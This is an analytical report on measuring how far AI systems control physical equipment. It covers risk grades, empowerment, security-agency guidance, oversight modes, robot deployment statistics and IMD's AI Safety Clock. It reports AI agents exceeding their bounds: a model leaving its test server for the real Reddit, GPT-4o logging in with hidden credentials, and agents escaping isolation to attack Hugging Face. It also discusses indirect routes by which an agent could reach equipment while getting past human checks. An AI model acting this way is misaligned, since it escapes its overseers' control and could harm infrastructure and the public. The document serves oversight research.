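| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The matrix is quick to use and, unlike autonomy levels, accounts for the fact that the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a factory. The water-works agent would get E.3 or E.4, depending on whether two devices with four settings each count as a limited set of actions. But many machines with very different hazards would get the same grades. A thermostat in a spare bedroom gets E.3 because it has a constrained impact on a physical environment, and a system with complete control of a simulation also gets E.3.

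Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics and suggest adding an action's speed, scale and reversibility. Those are three of the six parts in the water-works table, and adding them would make it much easier to distinguish the thermostat from a reservoir gate.

Two gaps would remain. An agent that deletes a company's customer records acts directly on something real but not physical, so it fits none of the three environments well. It is also doubtful that every system that only observes should be graded E.0. A false reading from a monitoring system can lead an operator to open the wrong valve, in which case the system's influence is mediated, not zero. A reviewer would have to ask what people do with a system's observations before giving it the lowest grade.

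### Empowerment

Information theory offers a measure of control that doesn't need anyone to grade impact by eye. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed treating the path from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could put into what it senses later. If A is a sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading when the sequence ends,

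empowerment = max I(A; S)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing either variable reveals about the other. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, not what it usually does. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses, and log₂ N bits if it can reliably produce N distinguishable outcomes.

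The pump and valve at the water works have 16 combinations of settings. If the sensors can distinguish all 16 outcomes, the agent has log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of empowerment. If the float switch blocks the four worst combinations, and requesting one of them has the same effect as requesting a permitted one, 12 outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits.

The switch has removed every setting that could flood the tank, but empowerment has fallen by only about 10%. It would have fallen by the same amount if the switch had blocked four harmless settings. Even without the switch, empowerment would have fallen to 3.58 bits if the flow meter could not tell the pump's two fastest speeds apart, because this too leaves 12 distinguishable outcomes. Judged by empowerment alone, a less precise meter would therefore seem as good a safeguard as the switch.

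The flaw is clearest with a set of lamps. An agent that can switch four lamps on and off in view of a camera can make 16 patterns, which gives it 4 bits, as much as the pump and valve. Ten lamps give it 10 bits. Klyubin and colleagues designed the measure as a general account of why animals and machines benefit from having options, not as an estimate of harm. They observed that empowerment would favour keeping an ability to make flashes in the dark, whether or not the flashes were useful.

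*Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes the measure as combining influence over the world with the ability to perceive that influence. The perception requirement makes the measure awkward for risk assessment. If the water works discharged a chemical into a river and had no sensor downstream, the agent's control over the river would add nothing to its empowerment. Measuring the channel to a regulator's sensors instead of the agent's own could correct this, but the result would no longer be the quantity Klyubin and colleagues defined.

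*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule. This is a poor measure of hazard because equipment scores higher when it uses less energy to provide the same empowerment. A 15-kilowatt pump and a set of four lamps drawing 40 watts in total each provide 4 bits, so over the same period the lamps would score about 375 times as high. A measure of danger would have to weight each outcome by the energy or material it releases, and most of the useful information would then come from the weights.

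### Estimating empowerment for language models

Counting outcomes is easy for a pump but not for an agent that reads and writes text, because two different sentences may describe the same state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained a program to compare an agent's observations and actions with what it later observed. Their version of the measure, "effective empowerment", uses the actions an agent takes instead of the best possible choice, so it is closer to measuring the control an agent exercises, while the original measures the control it could exercise.

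Effective empowerment was tested in puzzles, copies of websites and simulated customer service. In three of four kinds of website task, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth showed no clear relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In one customer-service setting the ranking was reversed, because weaker models invented many invalid tool calls and the measure counted the varied error messages as control.

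Another exception is more relevant to safety. One model scored unexpectedly high on tasks in a copy of Reddit, even though it did the tasks badly. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the high score as inflated because the browsing did not help with the tasks. The score does overstate the model's capability, but it is a useful warning for a reviewer who wants to know how far an agent can reach.

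The measure also rose when an agent gained access to more of its environment. In a test where GPT-4o had to find a hidden username and password, it logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero, which can happen because the method is approximate. An agent that logged in to a pump controller might produce a similar jump. But these experiments involved no equipment, and a jump in bits would not show whether the agent had reached the controller of a pump or of a set of lamps.

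### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, with particular attention to language models and agents.

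The agencies classify uses of AI by their level in the Purdue model, a standard diagram of industrial networks. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, level 1 contains their local controllers, and levels 2 and 3 contain the systems that supervise a process or a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect a failing machine. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant.

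The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can make up plausible information. They also advise operators to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them and AI may be too slow for processes with strict timing. This advice does not ban closed-loop control, but it is hard to reconcile with the 24 unapproved changes a day at the water works.

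They recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing access to the plant's network. The data could go through a one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps an audit record. A reviewer can check this arrangement more easily than a promise that an agent will only read data, because it limits what the agent can do even if an attacker takes it over.

CISA and its partners also want a way to return each AI-supported process to ordinary automation or manual control. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The switch to manual control is worth testing in practice, because a plant could have a documented manual mode that nobody on the night shift knows how to use.

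The guidance doesn't include a score for coupling, and an AI system's Purdue level doesn't measure it because the level only shows where the software sits. A small model at level 1 may only flag odd sensor readings, while an agent at level 4 may have permission to send commands that reach a valve. A reviewer needs to trace the system's commands to their destination to judge how closely it is coupled to equipment.

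According to the agencies, read-only systems also carry risk. False alarms can cause needless shutdowns or distract operators, and attackers who obtain a central store of plant data can use it to plan more targeted damage. Read-only access therefore belongs above zero on the scale of direction, though still at the low end.

### Choosing how people oversee the system

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) considers how much human control each task in critical infrastructure needs. It distinguishes four modes of oversight and chooses among them mainly by how fast the task is and how serious an error would be.

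| Mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Take no routine part | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action beforehand | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Crises and large-scale failures |

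They expect one system to use several modes, at the same time or in turn. For robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams, they recommend that people watch routine inspections and approve any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service.

An action can be risky enough to warrant human approval but have to happen too fast for anyone to give it. For example, a wrong command to a power grid could black out a city, but some grid commands must take effect within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation in such cases if the system's design and safeguards ensure that it fails safely. CISA and its partners are less permissive and advise limiting AI control without a human in the loop, but both approaches rely on protection that works without the AI.

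Sharma and Pursiainen give no numerical cut-off between the modes and no data on how well they work. Process safety time could provide a cut-off. If it is shorter than a person's realistic response time, a person can prevent the damage only by approving individual actions, and where there is no time for approval either, the plant has to depend on automatic protection. If it is much longer, watching may be enough.

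At the water works, 40 minutes is long enough for an operator in the control room to correct a mistake, but only if the operator is watching. Approving all 30 changes, at ten minutes each, would take five hours a day instead of one. Requiring approval only for changes that can raise the water level faster than it falls would take less time and focus the operator's attention where coupling is tightest. An engineer could work out which of the 16 combinations can raise the level that fast.

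### Reaching equipment indirectly

A sceptic could object that direct coupling hardly matters, because software can affect the physical world without a direct connection to equipment. An agent with an email account and a budget can order chemicals or hire a contractor to turn a valve. An agent that can break into computers may reach a controller that isn't on its list of tools, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems outside their evaluation. On this view, a measure of direct coupling alone could give a low score to some of the most dangerous agents.

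Direct control of equipment isn't the only way an AI system can cause harm, but the usual argument for measuring it separately is that indirect routes are slower and give people more chances to stop the action. A supplier may query an order, a contractor may refuse to open a valve that would flood the site, and delivery can take days. Direct control removes these obstacles and leaves only the plant's own protection.

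This reply is convincing for accidents. An agent that orders the wrong chemical by mistake will probably not also persuade three people to overlook the error. The reply is weaker if the agent, or someone using it, is trying to cause harm. Suppose three people have to let an order through, and each would stop it half the time. The order then succeeds one time in eight. If the agent can try 20 suppliers, each with its own three people, it has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be lower if suppliers warn one another, or higher if each person sees only a harmless-looking part of the plan.

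The reply also doesn't cover networks very well. Breaking into a controller may take weeks, but once inside, an agent can send commands as fast as a system with an official connection. The tank still takes 40 minutes to overflow, but the operator may not know the agent is there.

Existing measures only partly cover these routes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environment covers people who act on an agent's outputs, but does not distinguish a cautious engineer from a careless one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out an agent's indirect influence on the beliefs and actions of others.

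A better measure would have to examine each route separately. For networks, testers could start from the agent's own machine and see which controllers they can reach, regardless of the agent's permissions. For purchases, they could record how much the agent can spend without a person's approval, which goods it can buy and how soon they would arrive. They would then assess what the agent could reach by each route using the same criteria as for a direct connection, such as the energy involved and how quickly it could cause damage.

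When an operator acts on the agent's advice, the most informative figure may be how often they follow it unchanged. A high rate, such as 98 out of 100 recommendations, may mean only that the advice is good. Harmless test requests, like those suggested earlier for approvals, would show whether the operator also follows advice that is clearly wrong. If so, the agent is close to controlling the plant, even though it has permission only to advise.

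Such a measure would also need records from more than one organisation. The agent's log may end when it sends an email, while the contractor's record of opening the valve is in another company's files and doesn't mention an AI system. Unless someone connects the two records, an investigator would see only a routine email and an ordinary human error.

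## Tracking physical deployment across the economy

An engineer can work out how closely one agent is tied to one pump, but a government that wants to know whether the danger is growing needs to know how many pumps and other machines AI systems control across the country, and how that number changes each year. Trade associations and market researchers publish plenty of robot statistics, but none of the series below separates machines that repeat a fixed program from those that take commands from a general-purpose model, meaning one that can attempt many kinds of task, such as Claude or GPT-5.

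### The quantity to measure

For one kind of machine, such as water pumps, let N be the number in use and G the number that accept commands from a general-purpose model without a person approving each action. G/N is then the share of pumps under such control. Combining different kinds of machine requires a weight, h, for the harm that one machine of each kind could do:

weighted share = Σ(h × G) / Σ(h × N)

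The symbol Σ means adding up over all the kinds of machine.

In a hypothetical town with 10,000 robot vacuum cleaners and 100 large pumps, general-purpose models control 2,000 of the vacuum cleaners and five of the pumps, or 19.9% of all the machines. If a pump counts 1,000 times as much as a vacuum cleaner, the weighted share is 6.4%. If the water company then connects 20 more of the pumps to these models, the unweighted share rises only to 20.0%, but the weighted share rises to 24.5%.

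The weight of 1,000 is invented, and a weight of 100 would give 12.5% before the change and 22.5% after it. The level therefore depends heavily on a judgement about harm, although the rise is large with either weight. The numerator is also worth tracking separately, because if the town doubled both its total pumps and its AI-controlled pumps, the share under AI control would stay the same while twice as many AI-controlled pumps could cause a flood.

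### The main series

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the longest-running robot counts. Its latest figures, from September 2026, are in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Two market research companies, IDC and Counterpoint Research, also estimate humanoid robot shipments. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's estimates, and *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Counterpoint's.

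| Machines | Who counts | What the figure covers | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | IFR, yearly | Estimated stock | 5 million in 2025 |
| New industrial robots | IFR, yearly | Installations, or shipments in their place | More than 600,000 in 2025 |
| Professional service robots | IFR, yearly | Sales by a sample of suppliers | Almost 250,000 in 2025 |
| Consumer robots | IFR, yearly | Sales by a sample of suppliers | 34.2 million in 2025 |
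| Full-size humanoids | IFR, yearly | Sales for commercial and professional use | About 7,000 in 2025 |
| Humanoids | IDC | Shipments | Nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| Humanoids | Counterpoint, quarterly | Shipments | More than 38,000 from January to September 2026 |
| Waymo robotaxis | The company | Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million in total by June 2026 |

### Industrial robots

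According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), IFR's count of industrial robots covers nearly the whole market. An industrial robot must be reprogrammable, adaptable to different jobs and able to move along at least three axes. IFR sorts robots by mechanical structure, by the customer's industry and by task, such as welding or packing. It would count an arm that repeats one weld all day and an identical arm directed by a language model in the same way, as welding robots. IFR also asks suppliers for separate numbers of mobile manipulators and cobots (robots built to work close to people), but these categories describe the machine, not the software that controls it.

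The figure of 5 million robots in use is mostly calculated. Japan's robot association reports the stock there, but for other countries IFR adds up 12 years of installations and assumes that every robot leaves service after 12 years. The total grew by 9% in 2025, or about 410,000, while factories installed more than 600,000 new robots. Roughly 190,000 old robots were therefore dropped from the count, most of them because they had reached the age limit, not because they were known to have been scrapped. Müller cites an older study in which the average life was closer to 15 years, and expects cheap robots to last less than five. If cheap models take a larger share of the market, the official stock will increasingly include robots that owners have already thrown away.

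### Service robots

Service robots do jobs outside the usual factory work, such as cleaning floors, carrying goods or guiding visitors. The IFR asks each supplier for only eight numbers, covering robots sold and robots available for hire, by application and by type of movement, for each of two years. This survey, too, does not separate robots by the software that controls them.

Even the word "robot" is a poor guide to autonomy in these figures. *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), states that "a robot is autonomous by definition", but its statistics for surgery, firefighting, disaster relief and security also include machines that a person operates by remote control. The statistics exclude military robots, passenger vehicles and most drones, so they omit some of the machines with the greatest capacity for harm.

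The service and industrial series also overlap. When a wheeled platform carries a robot arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. Adding the two series would count the machine twice.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports minimum figures for service robot sales because it doesn't scale its sample up to the whole industry. The edition that Müller and colleagues describe had data from 294 of 944 known suppliers, 51 of which had sold nothing yet. The sample changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparisons between editions. *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) reported sales of more than 205,000 professional service robots in 2023. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reported more than 199,000 for 2024 and described this as 9% growth, although comparing the two published totals would give a fall of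 about 3%.

Comparing sales totals from different editions exaggerates growth in consumer robots. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) put 2024 sales at close to 20 million. The 34.2 million for 2025 would be a 71% rise from that figure, but IFR reports 37%. The growth rate within one edition is the safer figure for a trend because IFR asks each year's suppliers about both years.

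### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are probably the machines people most associate with general-purpose AI, and their counts are the least settled. IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). These totals are fairly close, but the reported growth rates differ widely. IDC's rise of 432% implies about 4,700 shipments in the first half of 2025, while Counterpoint's rise of nearly 300% implies about 5,500. Because these starting figures are so small, a difference of about 800 robots changes the growth rate considerably.

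Reports of IDC's figures also differ on China's share of the market. Koetsier puts it at 95%, whereas TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9%, or more than 19,000 robots. One figure may be based on where the manufacturers are located and the other on where the robots went. That difference would matter greatly to a country trying to estimate how many robots are working on its territory.

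The IFR's figure of 7,000 is lower partly because it includes only robots that are taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. It also covers 2025 rather than 2026.

IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a questionnaire for humanoid makers, is the closest IFR comes to measuring control. It includes a checkbox for "Autonomous operation (no teleoperation/remote-control)". IFR collected the answers for 2025 by March 2026 but gave no figure for autonomous operation in its September announcement. It said only that most current applications are specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely.

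Publishing the ticks would help only a little. Suppliers report numbers of robots by height, but they tick the box once for their product, so a maker that sold 5,000 robots and one that sold five would each add one tick. A robot that runs without remote control may also be following a fixed program, and one commanded by a general-purpose model may still need approval for each action. It would be more useful to ask suppliers how many robots they sold with a general-purpose model, and how many of those require approvals by default.

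### Driverless taxis

IFR does not cover driverless taxis, which it leaves to the car industry. Waymo's mileage is the best-documented series, and it has grown quickly. IIHS's comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, so most of Waymo's running total of 271.3 million must be more recent. A running total can only go up, so a regulator would need yearly or monthly mileage to notice a company shrinking its service.

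A robotaxi fleet count includes cars parked in a depot, and a count of paid trips leaves out the miles driven empty. Total miles driven is therefore the best of the three measures for comparing use with harm. Fleet size is more useful for estimating how many cars a single faulty update could affect.

Driverless taxis belong with machines run by learned software, since their developers train much of that software on driving data. They don't belong in G as defined above, because the software is built for driving and the car doesn't take commands from a general-purpose model that could also write a report. A category for "AI-controlled machines" that combined driverless taxis with G would mostly track the taxis, so a rise in it would be weak evidence about agents connected to pumps.

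### Which parts of the formula have data

Data on N is reasonable for industrial robots and partial for service robots and humanoids. Robot statistics don't cover pumps, valves and circuit breakers, though owners presumably have lists of their equipment.

Few data are available for estimating the weight h. IFR collects the load capacities of industrial robots, but only for Germany. A heavy load can do more damage than a light one, so load capacity would be a crude starting point for estimating h. IFR's service robot categories also distinguish delivery robots that work among trained staff from those that meet the public. Neither source covers how quickly harm could occur or whether anyone could stop it. Engineers have to examine those factors plant by plant.

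None of these series gives a value for G. Dividing humanoid shipments by the industrial stock, or treating growth in either as a sign of growing AI control, means guessing G's numerator from its denominator.

### Machines on paper and machines at work

A shipped robot may not be working. IFR prefers to count installations but accepts shipment figures from suppliers that can't report installations, and Müller warns that a shipped robot may still be in transit, in storage or with the company fitting it into a production line. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not yet doing productive work. Research institutes and companies had bought some of them to collect data for improving AI models, and carmakers' pilot projects usually used a few robots, sometimes dozens.

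Orders and forecasts are even less direct measures of deployment. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, according to IT之家, but in the same report Counterpoint describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Bank of America's research arm estimated that companies would ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, they had shipped about 38,000 by the end of September, so reaching the forecast would take 52,000 in the last three months, more than three times as many as in the previous three.

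Some of these machines are now in regular use. IT之家 reports that the manufacturer Galbot's pharmacy project has gone from a pilot to daily operation, and that Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots in a chain of theme parks by the end of 2026. A good series would record such changes by counting robots at work on a fixed date each year rather than robots shipped.

### Growth where little can go wrong

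Consumer robots make up more than 99% of the service robots in IFR's 2025 figures, even before allowing for overlaps between categories. Domestic machines such as vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers were by far the largest consumer group in 2024. A 1% increase in consumer sales would add 342,000 robots, more than all the professional service robots IFR counted in 2025. A chart of total service robots would therefore mostly show household machines.

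Most of the recent growth in humanoids has also come from visitor services in parks, shops and other public places, according to Counterpoint. These robots can still knock over a child, so a risk measure should give them some weight, but they cannot cut off a city's water. If total shipments doubled because theme parks bought more guides, the risk to infrastructure would not change.

### Control that arrives by software

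The opposite error is to miss a change in risk because it involves no new robots. The hypothetical water works has no robots, since its pump and valve don't count as industrial robots. If 1,000 plants like it connected AI agents, IFR's figures would stay the same.

Industrial robots are reprogrammable by definition, so existing ones can also come under AI control without appearing in the sales figures. If owners connected 1% of the 5 million now in use to general-purpose models, that would put 50,000 machines under AI control, more than all the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026. The number of robots in use would stay the same, and counts of public tools would probably miss most of these connections too.

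Robot sales could slow while adoption of AI control speeds up, if companies found it cheaper to improve the software of their old machines than to replace them. Robot counts are better suited to questions about manufacturing investment, which is what IFR designed them for. Müller describes their purpose as informing the robotics industry about itself.

### Asking the operators

Suppliers can't know what customers later connect to their equipment, so the numerator has to come mostly from the organisations that run the equipment. In 2024, a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed AI in American critical infrastructure. Operators had used AI for years to predict events and detect anomalies, especially in cyber defence. Generative AI was making more uses possible, including customer chatbots, faster programming and agents that could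 take actions. The workshop recommended ways to manage these uses and urged caution with newer AI in sensitive or critical tasks.

Those uses show why the question "Do you use AI?" is too broad. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 water companies use AI somewhere, 100 use it to analyse plant data, ten let it change settings, and four let a general-purpose model change them without approval. The headline figure would be 60%, but the relevant figure would be 0.4%. Wider use of chatbots could raise the headline figure to 70% without changing the relevant one.

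Small numbers also make sampling difficult. If a survey randomly picked 300 of these 1,000 companies, it would have a 24% chance of missing all four (0.7⁴). A regulator could reduce this problem by questioning every large operator and a sample of the small ones. That design would fit CSET's finding that operators' resources differ widely and strongly affect their prospects of adopting AI. The results should also give the number of people served, because 0.4% would be very misleading if the four companies supplied half the population.

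It may not be obvious who at a company should answer a survey. The workshop found that responsibility for AI risk was often unclear within companies, and one participant called it a "hot potato". A head of IT may know which AI products the company has bought but not that a plant engineer has connected one to a controller. A survey would work better if it asked what equipment the software is connected to, what commands it can send and what approvals are required, and if a few answers were then checked on site.

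The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partners helps with wording such questions because it describes where each type of AI typically runs in an industrial network, but it does not count plants. Anthropic's study of tool calls and Stein's census of public tools offer newer data on what agents do and can do, but neither samples power stations or water companies, so neither can supply G for them.

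### Incident reports as a check

Another approach is to look for the harm. If AI systems were taking control of much more equipment, reports of accidents involving them should eventually increase. But a count of reports combines three quantities:

reported incidents = machines × incidents per machine × share reported

The number of incident reports can stay the same while the number of machines doubles, if each machine has half as many incidents or if companies report half as large a share of them. The number can also rise because journalists have become more interested, especially in databases compiled from news stories. Mandatory reports are less affected because a rule sets who must report and what counts, but they are comparable over time only while the rule stays the same.

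The number of crashes recorded for driverless cars depends on the reporting rule. Of the 736 reported crashes that IIHS reviewed, its researchers kept only about 162 for their comparison with human drivers. If the reporting rule had used their stricter standard from the start, the official total would have been that much lower without any change in how the cars drove. California's 2026 change from reporting disengagements to reporting system failures creates a similar break in the data. The new rule covers fewer kinds of takeover, so a lower number would not be evidence of fewer problems.

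When a reporting rule changes, a regulator can keep incident counts roughly comparable by collecting reports under both the old and new rules for a year. If companies filed 1,000 reports under the old rule and 400 under the new one for the same period, a later count of 500 under the new rule would be a 25% rise rather than a 50% fall. This correction is approximate because the mix of incidents may change, and it adds paperwork for companies during the overlap.

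Reporting rules are less settled for AI in infrastructure. CSET reported in 2024 that operators had established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but nothing comparable for AI, and that they needed clarity on what counts as an AI incident and which incidents to report. A water utility might record a flood and a wrong pump setting without recording that an AI agent chose the setting. Adding questions to existing accident forms about whether software chose the last command, and which software, would probably reveal more than a separate AI database that plant managers don't know about.

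The absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety when few machines are involved. If four plants ran under a general-purpose model for a year without a flood, the calculation used earlier for fatal crashes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 0.75 floods per plant per year. But a single well-documented flood would prove that at least one plant had given such a model control, so the missing numerator could not be zero.

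## Combining autonomy and physical reach in one risk index

A robot count or an autonomy level measures only part of how dangerous AI has become, so some organisations combine several indicators into a composite index, a single number or grade. They have to decide which indicators to include, how much weight to give each one, and whether a low score on one can offset a high score on another. These choices differ greatly between the AI Safety Clock, which a business school runs for the public, and TrustX ARC, a classification that companies can apply to their own agents.

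### The AI Safety Clock

IMD (2024) launched its clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. The school took the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to warn of nuclear war and, more recently, other catastrophes. On IMD's clock, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning an advanced AI system acting outside human control, could do significant harm.

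IMD's *AI Safety Clock* website lists three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without human input, and execution is its ability to act on the physical world. Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the clock, called execution "integration with physical systems" in an essay for TIME. IMD's software follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and its staff add their own research and expert opinions. The dial covers only the hour from 11 p.m. to midnight (IMD, December 2024), so Wade could describe the first reading as "about halfway there".

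| Date | Minutes to midnight | Average pace since the last reading | What IMD listed under execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | Limited effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | About 1 minute a month | Defence ties and emerging military use |
| February 2025 | 24 | About 0.9 | Deregulation, weapons, companies' shift away from safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | About 0.6 | Weapons, humanoid robots, US policy, critical infrastructure |
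| March 2026 | 18 | About 0.3 | Robots, critical infrastructure, military systems |

The website still gave 18 minutes on 5 September 2026.

The clock was moving more slowly by September 2025, and it slowed again in 2026. IMD (2025) presented the four-minute move of September 2025 as the largest yet and as a sign that risk was rising faster, but it came nearly seven months after the previous move. The slowdown matters only if every minute stands for the same amount of risk, and IMD doesn't say that it does. IMD gives no weights for the three dimensions and no rule for turning evidence into minutes, either on its website or in its articles explaining the moves of December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026.

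### What moves the hand

IMD's definition of execution shifts. Its website describes execution as the ability to perform physical tasks, but also includes reach into social networks and gives market manipulation as an example of possible harm. In December 2024, IMD described this third factor as links between AI and critical infrastructure. Its list of the first year's changes puts deregulation under execution, although a change in the law does not connect an AI system to any equipment. IMD (2026) also mentions a US Department of Transportation plan to draft regulations with AI as one sign that AI was entering critical infrastructure, although drafting regulations is office work.

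IMD counts market manipulation, humanoid robots and government policy under one heading, execution, so a rise in execution doesn't show that AI systems control more physical equipment. IMD still has good reason to watch for AI systems that manipulate markets, because they could do great harm.

Regulation also affects the reading. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade explains that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments put meaningful guardrails in place. He writes that the European Union's AI Act helped push it back, while the veto of a safety bill in California moved it forward. The reading therefore combines the danger and the response to it. If new agents moved the clock forward four minutes and a new law moved it back four, the reading would be the same as if neither had happened. And if IMD moves the clock back when a law takes effect, that move can't later serve as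 evidence that the law worked.

The five readings published so far, over 18 months, have only moved towards midnight, whereas the Doomsday Clock has moved back eight times and forward 18, according to Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*. Five readings are too few to show a bias, particularly as AI became much more capable over those months.

News coverage could also drive the reading. IMD does not explain how it uses its feeds, but its reasons for the March 2026 move include a count of product launches (four flagship models in 25 days) and a company's ambition (a planned Tesla factory with a target of up to ten million humanoid robots a year). The feeds would probably miss a water company quietly connecting an agent to its pumps. IMD could check whether its readings follow the number of news stories about AI more closely than they follow independent series such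 as driverless miles, but it would need many more readings first.

The clock is weakest as a prediction, because IMD names no event that would show a reading to be wrong. Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled AI could do harm, whether or not it does. Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity* lists the dangers IMD has in mind, including AI control of weapons and disruption of energy or water supplies, but gives no threshold or date for any of them. A reading of 18 minutes would be consistent with either a disaster next month or a decade without one.

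IMD replies that the clock is "a signal of trends" and not a forecast. It compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket, and says it uses numbers to highlight trends and start discussions. That fairly describes a tool for raising awareness, but Wade claimed more at the launch, when he said the reading measured how close the world is to a tipping point and rested on "hard data". That claim needs stronger evidence than a claim about whether risk is rising or falling, which can also be wrong.

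The March 2026 article comes closest to offering a test, listing developments that could move the clock next, such as fully autonomous agents that operate continuously across organisations with little oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated, was arguably a step in that direction, but the reading had not changed by early September. IMD has gone almost seven months between moves before, so this doesn't count as a failure. But if IMD had stated a threshold, readers could have judged whether the attack crossed it.

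Reliability would be easier to check. IMD defends its use of several experts by citing research that found combined assessments more accurate, especially when each person works independently. If IMD published those separate assessments, readers could see whether the experts all set the clock near 18 minutes to midnight or ranged from 5 to 40.

Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* complains that IMD's clock lacks the scientific backing of the original, and that a subsidiary of the Saudi development project NEOM funded Wade's post. The funding is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show whether the clock's reading is too high or too low. Scientific backing may not be enough to make a reading accurate, either. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, by fasterplease, argues that the older clock's moves have followed elite anxiety at least as much as calculated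 danger, and points out that its keepers moved it away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near-misses.

### Can one factor make up for another?

Even if IMD had perfect scores for its three dimensions, the result would depend on how it combined them. Take two invented systems, scored from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.9 for sophistication, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for physical reach. System B scores 0.6 for all three. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which for A gives

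(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.43

| Rule | System A | System B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A gain in one factor fully makes up for an equal loss in another |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | High scores only partly make up for a low one, and a zero makes the result zero |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | The lowest factor limits the risk |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | One high factor is enough |

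A is the riskier system under the first and last rules, and B under the other two.

The two means also weight changes differently. If A's physical reach rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its arithmetic mean rises from 0.63 to 0.67, just as it would if autonomy rose from 0.9 to 1. The geometric mean rises from 0.43 to 0.55 for the extra reach but only to 0.45 for the extra autonomy. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore assumes that giving an almost disconnected system some control over equipment matters much more than removing the last bit of supervision.

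IMD argues that even a very sophisticated and autonomous AI poses only a limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. On this view, a plain average would be the wrong rule, because high scores for sophistication and autonomy can't fully make up for a lack of reach. The geometric mean or the minimum fits the argument better. IMD has not made public whether it uses a plain average.

For accidents with equipment, the argument holds for autonomy and physical coupling. An agent that runs unsupervised but controls nothing physical can't overflow a tank, and an agent probably won't if its every command is carefully checked. The argument works less well for sophistication. The flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous without advanced reasoning. A system that scores 0.1 for sophistication and 0.9 for both autonomy and reach has the same geometric mean as System A, 0.43, but may well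 be more likely to injure someone. Greater sophistication can reduce a system's mistakes but also make it more useful to an attacker, so an index can't simply treat a higher sophistication score as higher risk.

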